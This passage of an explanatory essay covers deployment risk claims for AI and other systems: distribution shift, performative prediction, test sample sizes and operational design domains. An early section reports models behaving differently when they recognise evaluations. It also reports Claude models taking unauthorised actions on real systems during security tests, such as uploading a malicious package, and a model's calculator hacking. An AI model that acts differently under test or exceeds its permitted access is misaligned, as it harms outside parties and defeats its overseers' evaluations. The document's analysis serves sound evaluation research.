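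If recognition is the only thing that changes the model's behaviour, similar recognition rates are reassuring because they imply similar misbehaviour rates. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it takes for real and never in those it takes for tests. It would misbehave in 0.01% of conversations in a traditional test that it recognises 99% of the time, compared with 0.946% in real use and 0.949% in the replay.

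That condition may not hold. The model could respond to a cue that the detector doesn't use and the reasoning doesn't mention. The 5% of replayed conversations that look like tests could also differ in kind from the 5% of real ones that do. Even the small gap between 5.38% and 5.12% amounts to 260 conversations in 100,000, whereas GPT-5.4's calculator hacking, which the simulator failed to forecast, occurred in only 35 of 100,000 replies.

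The experiment also doesn't show whether a new model would detect that a different model had written the earlier replies, because GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations.

Outside evaluators have the same concern about traditional tests. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed models in a simulated AI laboratory as research assistants to see whether they would sabotage safety research. The models could tell evaluation from deployment, but differed in how often they mentioned unprompted that they might be in an evaluation. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR's main disagreement with the report was about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, because the model's awareness of being evaluated may have weakened the results.

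### Models that acted on real systems during a test

The opposite mistake is to take the real world for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated.

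In July, Anthropic took such statements at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The September assessment withdraws that reading and says Anthropic should not have made strong claims about what a model believed based only on the model's own statements. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly judged in its reasoning that it was dealing with a real system for only about 1% of its actions.

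The researchers then replayed a decision point from the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real in 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in about 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was real stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. More evidence of reality did not change its behaviour, but a notice that access was not permitted cut the rate at which it engaged the target from 69% to 23%.

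Stated recognition and behaviour can therefore vary separately, so a similar rate of one is weaker evidence of a similar rate of the other.

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These figures don't estimate the risk in deployment, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke harmful behaviour and Anthropic doesn't know how often the necessary conditions, such as an impossible task with unclear permissions, occur in real use.

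The two newer models took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Suppose a model does harm in 40% of the situations it calls simulated and never in any others. Under the same conditions in the real world, its rate of harm could be anywhere from 0% to 40%, depending on how often it calls a real situation simulated. Simulator runs can't measure how often it makes that mistake, because every situation in them is simulated.

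Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. This happened in 9 of 43 test runs by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but XenoSpectrum's news report *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a similar dispute about why newer models behaved better. The improvement should carry over to deployment if it came from better training, but it may disappear there if the models behaved better because they were aware of being evaluated.

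Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits did not anticipate the four earlier incidents. None of its tests had used a security exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its scope. Anthropic has since added such tests, which make a repeat of those conditions easier to catch, but other combinations of conditions remain untested.

### Predictions that change outcomes

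When a bank judges a borrower to be risky, it charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. They write D(θ) for the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. Q is then a different distribution for each model, and the quantity of interest is the performative risk:

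PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with cases z drawn from D(θ).

The parameters θ appear twice because they determine both the predictions and the cases on which the predictions are scored.

This can make a useful model look bad. Suppose label shift holds at the second clinic, but the outcome is now whether a patient falls ill within a year. Without treatment, 48% of patients would be marker-positive and fall ill, and the model's error rate would be 14%. The clinic gives every marker-positive patient a treatment that prevents a quarter of these illnesses. The 48% falls to 36%, the 12% kept healthy by the treatment count as false alarms, and the error rate rises to 26%. A background trial with the predictions hidden from doctors would still have given 14%.

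Predictions can also be self-fulfilling, as in the bank's case. Suppose the bank has two equally large groups of borrowers. Before it uses a model, 70% of the high-risk group and 30% of the low-risk group default. The model predicts default rates of ½ + θ for the high-risk group and ½ − θ for the low-risk group. The resulting interest rates raise the high-risk group's actual default rate by 0.2 · θ and lower the low-risk group's by the same amount. This example adds numbers to the biased-coin example from Perdomo and colleagues. The loss is squared error.

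| Model | θ | Predicted default, high-risk group | Actual default, high-risk group | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on the old data | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Lowest performative risk | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

On the old data, the model with θ = 0.20 has a risk of 0.210. Its risk in use is lower because its predictions push the two groups further apart, which makes the outcomes easier to predict. The model with the lowest performative risk pushes the groups furthest apart and causes more high-risk borrowers to default, so a low performative risk does not ensure a good result for borrowers.

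### Stability and retraining

A model is performatively stable if no other model has lower risk on the distribution that it produces itself:

θ_PS minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] over θ, with z drawn from D(θ_PS).

Retraining a stable model on data collected after its release returns the same model. Retraining the bank's model from θ = 0.20 gives 0.24, then 0.248, then 0.2496, and so on towards the stable value of 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges in this way if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved by at least a fixed amount everywhere) and the distribution responds weakly enough to changes in the model. They also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of these conditions does not hold.

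Traffic forecasts could have no stable point. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever the forecast probability of a jam is at least 50%, so no jam forms. If the forecast is lower, they all take the road and it jams. Retraining then makes the forecast alternate between 100% and 0% forever.

Recent work avoids this problem by letting the learner draw its model at random. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) defines stability for such a learner. In the traffic example, the learner could choose with equal probability between a forecast of 50% and one just below it. Jams would then occur half the time, and no single forecast would do noticeably better on the resulting data. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of learning algorithms reaches stability however the distribution responds to the model.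 An algorithm's average loss must, in the long run, be no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight.

A stable model can still predict poorly. The stable traffic forecast has a squared error of about 0.25, the same as always predicting 50% for a coin toss. Reaching a stable point also requires releasing a series of models. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* aims to limit the number of releases, because a release often costs far more than collecting data.

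### Estimating performative risk before release

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes performativity as a distribution shift in response to deployment. Such a shift is harder to study in advance than an ordinary one because D(θ) doesn't exist until someone deploys θ, whereas the second clinic's patients exist before the model arrives. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) points out that samples are available only for models already in use, so judging any other model requires extrapolation. Unlimited data from the old model's deployment identify the new model's risk on the old model's distribution, but not the new model's performative risk.

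The connecting assumption must therefore describe how the distribution responds to the model, for example by limiting the response. Perdomo and colleagues call the map from models to distributions ε-sensitive if the distance between two resulting distributions is at most ε times the distance between the models. They measure the distance between distributions by how much probability has to move and how far. In the bank's case, ε is 0.2, and going from θ = 0 to θ = 0.20 moves 4% of the probability from one outcome to the other. The model's loss differs by at most 0.4 between the two outcomes, so its risk can change by at most 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.016. The risk on the old data is 0.210, so the performative risk must lie between 0.194 and 0.226. The true value is at the lower end, but it would have been at the upper end if the predictions had been self-defeating to the same degree.

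Like the radius of any bounded shift, ε has to be estimated or assumed. The bank could compare default rates before and after deploying its first model and assume that the response stays proportional. Drivers who all change their route at 50% would break that assumption.

The framework also assumes that releasing the same model twice produces the same distribution. This may not hold if people learn how the model works. Perdomo and colleagues simulate loan applicants who change features, such as their number of open credit lines, to get a better score without becoming more likely to repay. The same recorded features then describe a riskier group than before, so P(y|x) changes and covariate-shift weights produce wrong estimates.

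A staged release provides real outcomes, but a small stage may change the system too little to show the effects of full deployment. If 1% of drivers use a new route planner, traffic barely changes and the recommended roads stay clear, but those roads may jam if every driver uses it. A first stage with randomly chosen drivers would accurately measure the planner's risk when few people use it, which may differ from its risk when everyone does.

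## How to state a deployment risk claim

The same model and the same two sets of records have led to error rates from 0% to 100% at the second clinic. A doctor who hears only "the error rate will be 14%" can't tell where the number comes from or what would make it wrong, so whoever makes the claim should explain both.

### The parts of a claim

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting with the claim and then working out what evidence it needs. Its main example is California's reports on self-driving test cars, which record how often the automation disengaged. Companies choose their own routes and testing conditions, so a lower rate doesn't mean a safer car. The reports are useful for monitoring each company but were not designed for comparing companies.

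A claim about deployment risk needs nine parts. Here they are for the second clinic, if the evaluator decides to rely on label shift.

| Part | Entry for the second clinic |
|---|---|
| System and version | The marker rule, version 1: predict disease if the marker is positive |
| Population and period | Everyone tested at the second clinic in the next six months |
| Loss | 1 for any wrong prediction |
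| Data | 1,000 patients with diagnoses from the first clinic, and 1,000 marker results without diagnoses from the second |
| Connecting assumption | The marker is positive in the same share of ill patients, and in the same share of healthy ones, at both clinics |
| Estimate | 14% |
| Sampling error | 95% interval from about 10% to 18% |
| Evidence for the assumption | Both laboratories use the same test and threshold. At the hospital, 320 of 350 marker-positive patients were ill, as label shift predicts |
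| Grounds for withdrawal | Fewer than 90 of the first 100 marker-positive patients are ill, or more than 35 of 100 randomly chosen marker-negative patients are, or the laboratory changes its test |

Most of the sampling error comes from the 80% detection rate, which was measured on the first clinic's 200 ill patients. That rate has a standard error of 2.8 points, and each point changes the estimate by about 0.7, so more marker results from the second clinic would barely narrow the interval. The interval is also valid only under label shift, so the claim needs conditions for withdrawal. Under covariate shift, only about 80 of the first 100 marker-positive patients would be ill, and the chance of reaching 90 is below 1%. If label shift holds exactly, each of the two counts has less than a 1% chance of causing the claim to be wrongly withdrawn.

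A risk claim is ambiguous if it doesn't specify the population. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a system that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, sold with a promise of 90% accuracy. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs would correctly measure 94% and conclude that the seller had kept the promise, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs would correctly measure 86% and conclude the opposite. At Germany's ratio of cats to dogs, the accuracy would be 90.7%.

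A risk claim also depends on the period it covers. Platte and colleagues retested their unchanged phone-location models after 34 months, with a new phone and a person whose data was not used in training. The 5% quantile of precision was 0.39, 16.5 times the chance level. They also found that splitting the original recordings at random into training and test data had overstated performance for new people by 0.41. A score from such a split supports little beyond a claim about the same people in the same period.

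A deployment risk claim needs to state the unit over which loss is measured, such as a prompt or a single response. Kaur discusses a figure from Anthropic's 2023 report on its Claude 2 model, in which 4 of 328 test prompts led to a response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive single responses, so the rate per response is the one that matters to them, but Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

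Records that don't separate kinds of error cause a similar problem. If the second clinic knows only that 52 of 400 predictions were wrong, its risk could be anything from 0.13 to 1.3 per patient when a missed case counts as a loss of 10 and a false alarm as a loss of 1. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

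### The clinic's results side by side

The table collects the main answers for the second clinic. Unless a row says otherwise, the evaluator also has the first clinic's 1,000 records.

| Assumption | Extra data needed | Error rate at the second clinic | Can the evaluator check it before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0% to 100% | Nothing to check |
| Covariate shift | Marker results | 12.5% | Not from marker results, though a reliable disease rate would help |
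| Label shift | Marker results | 14% | Partly: a marker rate below 5% or above 80% would refute it |
| Many small random changes | Marker results | About 12.5%, with a standard deviation of 20 points | Partly |
| Total variation at most 0.4 | None | At most 48% | No: marker results give only a minimum distance |
| No case more than 3 times as likely | Marker results | 2% to 24% | No, for the same reason |
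| Error rises no more than disagreement with the critic | Marker results | At most 38%, before sampling error | No |
| The pattern at the hospital continues | Marker results, and diagnoses from the hospital | 14%, if 320 of 350 marker-positive patients there were ill | At the hospital, but not at the second clinic |
| The disease is equally common, but the marker responds differently | Marker results | 30% to 70% | Partly, by asking the laboratory |
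| The true rate is within a factor of 1.5 of a simulated 11% | A simulator | 7.3% to 16.5% | Only with some real diagnoses |
| The sampled patients resemble later ones | 400 diagnoses from the second clinic | 9.7% to 16.3% | Only in part, through a background trial |
| Label shift, and treatment prevents a quarter of the illnesses that the model correctly predicts | Marker results and evidence about the treatment | 26% | Partly, from earlier trials of the treatment |

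### What a clean test result supports

Safety reports on language models often state that no test prompt produced a harmful output. Kaur calculates the upper bound this result places on the harm rate. If the harm rate is p and the prompts are independent, the chance of no harmful output in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, that chance falls to 5% when p is 0.57%. The harm rate is therefore at most 0.57%, about 1 in 174, with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to prompts from the same distribution as the test prompts.

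Smaller bounds on the harm rate require far more prompts. The table shows how many prompts are needed for several levels of evidence, assuming none produces a harmful output. The rows about odds compare the harm rate at the top of each column with a rate half as large.

| What the clean result achieves | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles the odds of the lower rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
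| A model with the rate shown would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Multiplies the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Multiplies the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. That is enough for every row of the 1% column but only the first row of the 0.1% column. A model whose true rate of harmful outputs is 0.01% would produce none on a 520-prompt test about 95% of the time.

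The evidence required depends on how bad each wrong decision would be. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, and initially considers the two rates equally likely. That regulator needs the evidence in the last row.

Kaur also argues that, for harms that aren't too rare, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful output. This is true but less striking than it sounds. With 520 prompts, we would expect about five harmful outputs at a harm rate of 1% and about three at 0.5%, so even one harmful output favours the lower rate. The comparison doesn't apply to harms so serious that one example should stop a release.

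These sample sizes are also optimistic for most benchmarks, because many of their prompts often come from the same template. If each template supplied 25 prompts and results within a template had a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts would be equivalent to about 153 independent ones under Kaur's formula, and the bound would rise to roughly 2%.

AdvBench and HarmBench also differ from ordinary chat queries, and not only by Kaur's word-frequency measure. Comparing the prompts' meanings with a neural network gave almost the same gap. By other measures, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the chat queries.

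None of this shows how much the benchmarks differ from real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack prompts and thinks building one matters more than enlarging the benchmarks. Until one exists, a developer who applies the 0.57% bound to attacks in deployment needs a connecting assumption that outsiders can't easily check.

### Operational profiles

Engineers who test safety software use the term "operational profile" for the mix of situations a system meets in operation. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, writes that one of the main problems with reliability testing is that a result is specific to one profile.

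A typical case is the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor when, say, its temperature leaves the safe range. Each event that requires a shutdown is called a demand. At the Sizewell B power station in England, engineers ran 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim that the system fails at most once in 1,000 demands. The usual calculation assumes that each type of demand is as common in the tests as in operation, and the industrial standard IEC 61508 lists this assumption among its conditions.

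Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, show what engineers can still claim when the two profiles differ. Suppose a system passes every test, with nᵢ tests of type i, and type i makes up a share pᵢ of demands in operation. An upper limit for the failure rate, with confidence 1 − α, is approximately

ln(1/α) · (the largest value of pᵢ/nᵢ).

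This is the ordinary limit multiplied by the largest ratio of operational share to test share. It is in effect the density-ratio bound applied to types of demand.

In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests, only six of them of the rarest type. If the profiles match, the failure rate is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence. Now suppose the rarest type makes up 10.2% of real demands instead of 0.2%. Six successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% on that type, and 39% of 10.2% is 4.0%. The limit has risen 40-fold although the system has never failed a test. (The approximate formula gives 5.1%, which errs on the safe side.)

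Relatively few extra tests of rare types can remedy this. With 300 more tests of the rarest type, a 10-point rise in any one type's share would raise the limit by a factor of at most 2.3, with the largest increase coming from the next-rarest type. Adding 300 tests of every type, 1,500 in all, would keep the original 0.1% limit.

The same rule applies to prompts. If one type of request makes up 5% of a 520-prompt test and 25% of deployment, the 0.57% bound rises to about 2.9%. A type with no tests could fail every time, so the method needs overlap, meaning that the test includes every type that occurs in deployment. It also assumes that each type fails as often in use as in testing, which is covariate shift with types as the inputs. Both conditions are easier to defend for a reactor, where a safety analysis lists the possible demands and estimates their frequencies. Bishop says in *A Critical-System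 Assurance Manifesto* that engineers can define an input profile only in certain highly constrained situations, so it would be hard to define one for chatbot traffic.

### Operational design domains

If some situations are too uncertain, a developer can exclude them from both the claim and the product. An operational design domain is the conditions under which a developer intends a system to work, such as motorways in clear weather. The term comes from automated driving, where the international standard *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* sets out how to specify one.

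Most connecting assumptions are guesses about Q, whereas restricting the conditions in which a system operates changes Q. If a car disables self-driving in snow, developers don't need to know its self-driving accident rate in snow. But the car must recognise snow, so *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats detecting when a system leaves its domain as part of the safety argument. Developers also have to keep the domain within what they have tested. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) offers a way to derive the domain from data, which should help.

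A list of permitted conditions doesn't specify how often each one occurs. Both clinics fit the description "adults tested for this marker", but the model's error rate is 8% at one and perhaps 14% at the other. Wiesbrock therefore adds probabilities to the domain description, so that testers can draw representative cases and reweight old test results.

A narrower claim isn't always more certain. If the second clinic used the model only for marker-negative patients, its error rate would be 5% under covariate shift and 24% under label shift. For all patients, the two rates would differ by only 1.5 percentage points.

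*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes operational design domains for general-purpose AI models, with a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design rather than aircraft in general. The proposal suits a company that builds a product for one purpose, such as summarising medical notes. It is harder to apply to a general chatbot, because users choose what to ask. The developer would have to block uses it had not assessed, or at least measure how common they are.

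### Sensitivity analysis

Few assumptions hold exactly, so a good claim also includes a sensitivity analysis, which shows how much the estimate changes if the assumption is slightly wrong. The 14% estimate assumes that the marker is still positive in 80% of ill patients and 5% of healthy ones. Changing these figures while keeping the second clinic's marker rate at 50% gives the following results.

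| Marker positive in the ill | Marker positive in the healthy | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 5% | 10.6% |
| 80% | 5% | 14% |
| 80% | 10% | 15.7% |
| 75% | 5% | 17.9% |
| 72.5% | 5% | 20% |

The detection rate matters more than the false-alarm rate, so an evaluator with time for one check should check whether the second clinic's patients have an earlier or milder form of the disease, which the marker might miss. If the clinic accepts an error rate of up to 20% and the false-alarm rate stays at 5%, a doctor only has to judge whether the detection rate could fall below 72.5%.

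A deployment risk claim should also state its statistical assumptions, such as whether tests are independent. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), an assessor who assumes independence becomes nearly certain that the software is reliable as it passes more tests. A cautious assessor who allows for dependence gains confidence more slowly and eventually starts to lose it, even though the software keeps passing. This is probably because a long run of successes also makes it more plausible that the tests are repeating one another.

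### Methods that share an assumption

Evaluators sometimes support an estimate by showing that several methods agree. At the second clinic, the evaluator gets 12.5% whether they reweight the old patients, average the model's stated chances of error, or run a simulator with the right marker rate. All three methods assume that a marker result means what it meant at the first clinic, so their agreement is not evidence for that assumption. If label shift holds, all three are wrong by the same 1.5 points. Someone who thought covariate shift was 60% likely before seeing the results should still think so afterwards. The agreement does help to rule out arithmetic mistakes.

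Kaur describes a similar limit for safety tests. If a model recognises tests and follows a single policy in all of them, the results depend on the model's safety only through that policy. No number of different tests can then reveal more about its safety than the policy does.

Agreement between methods with different assumptions is stronger evidence than agreement between methods that share assumptions, because the different assumptions would have to fail in ways that give the same wrong answer. The estimates of the clinic's error rate under covariate shift and label shift roughly agree, but this is weak support because neither assumption allows for a laboratory with a different threshold.

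### Are conditional claims too weak for a release decision?

Leaving the conditions out of a risk claim doesn't remove them, even if listing them can look like a way to avoid the yes or no that a release committee has to give. "The model has an error rate of 8%" sounds firmer than the nine-part claim, but as a forecast for the second clinic it assumes that the patients there are like those at the first. The marker rate of 50% already shows that they aren't. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, make the general point when they write of "the inevitability of uncertainty" in claims about safety and reliability.

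The committee needs to settle only the conditions that would change its decision. If the second clinic accepts an error rate of up to 20%, it can release the model under either covariate shift or label shift, as long as the laboratory has confirmed that the threshold is the same. If it instead accepts a loss of up to 0.5 per patient, with each missed case counted as 10, the loss is 0.35 under covariate shift and 1.22 under label shift. The decision then depends on which shift is assumed, so the clinic should get some diagnoses before releasing the model.

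Regulators of automated driving already approve products on conditional claims. *A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) examines the European Union's first approval rules for automated driving systems, which limit approval to an operational design domain and leave much of the checking until after the cars are on sale. In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for driverless vehicles, which also require manufacturers to monitor performance after release and to equip vehicles with data recorders (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

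Eriksson criticizes the European approach, concluding that approval never resolves the uncertainty and that the public have become subjects in a continuing experiment. This is a better objection than the complaint that there are too many conditions, because it concerns who bears the risk if a condition fails. Conditions can also become excuses, since after an accident a developer can nearly always find one that didn't hold. Publishing the grounds for withdrawal before release makes that harder, but only if someone other than the developer can see the outcomes. Lin and colleagues point out that the company operating a system often has the most complete records and also an interest in the result.
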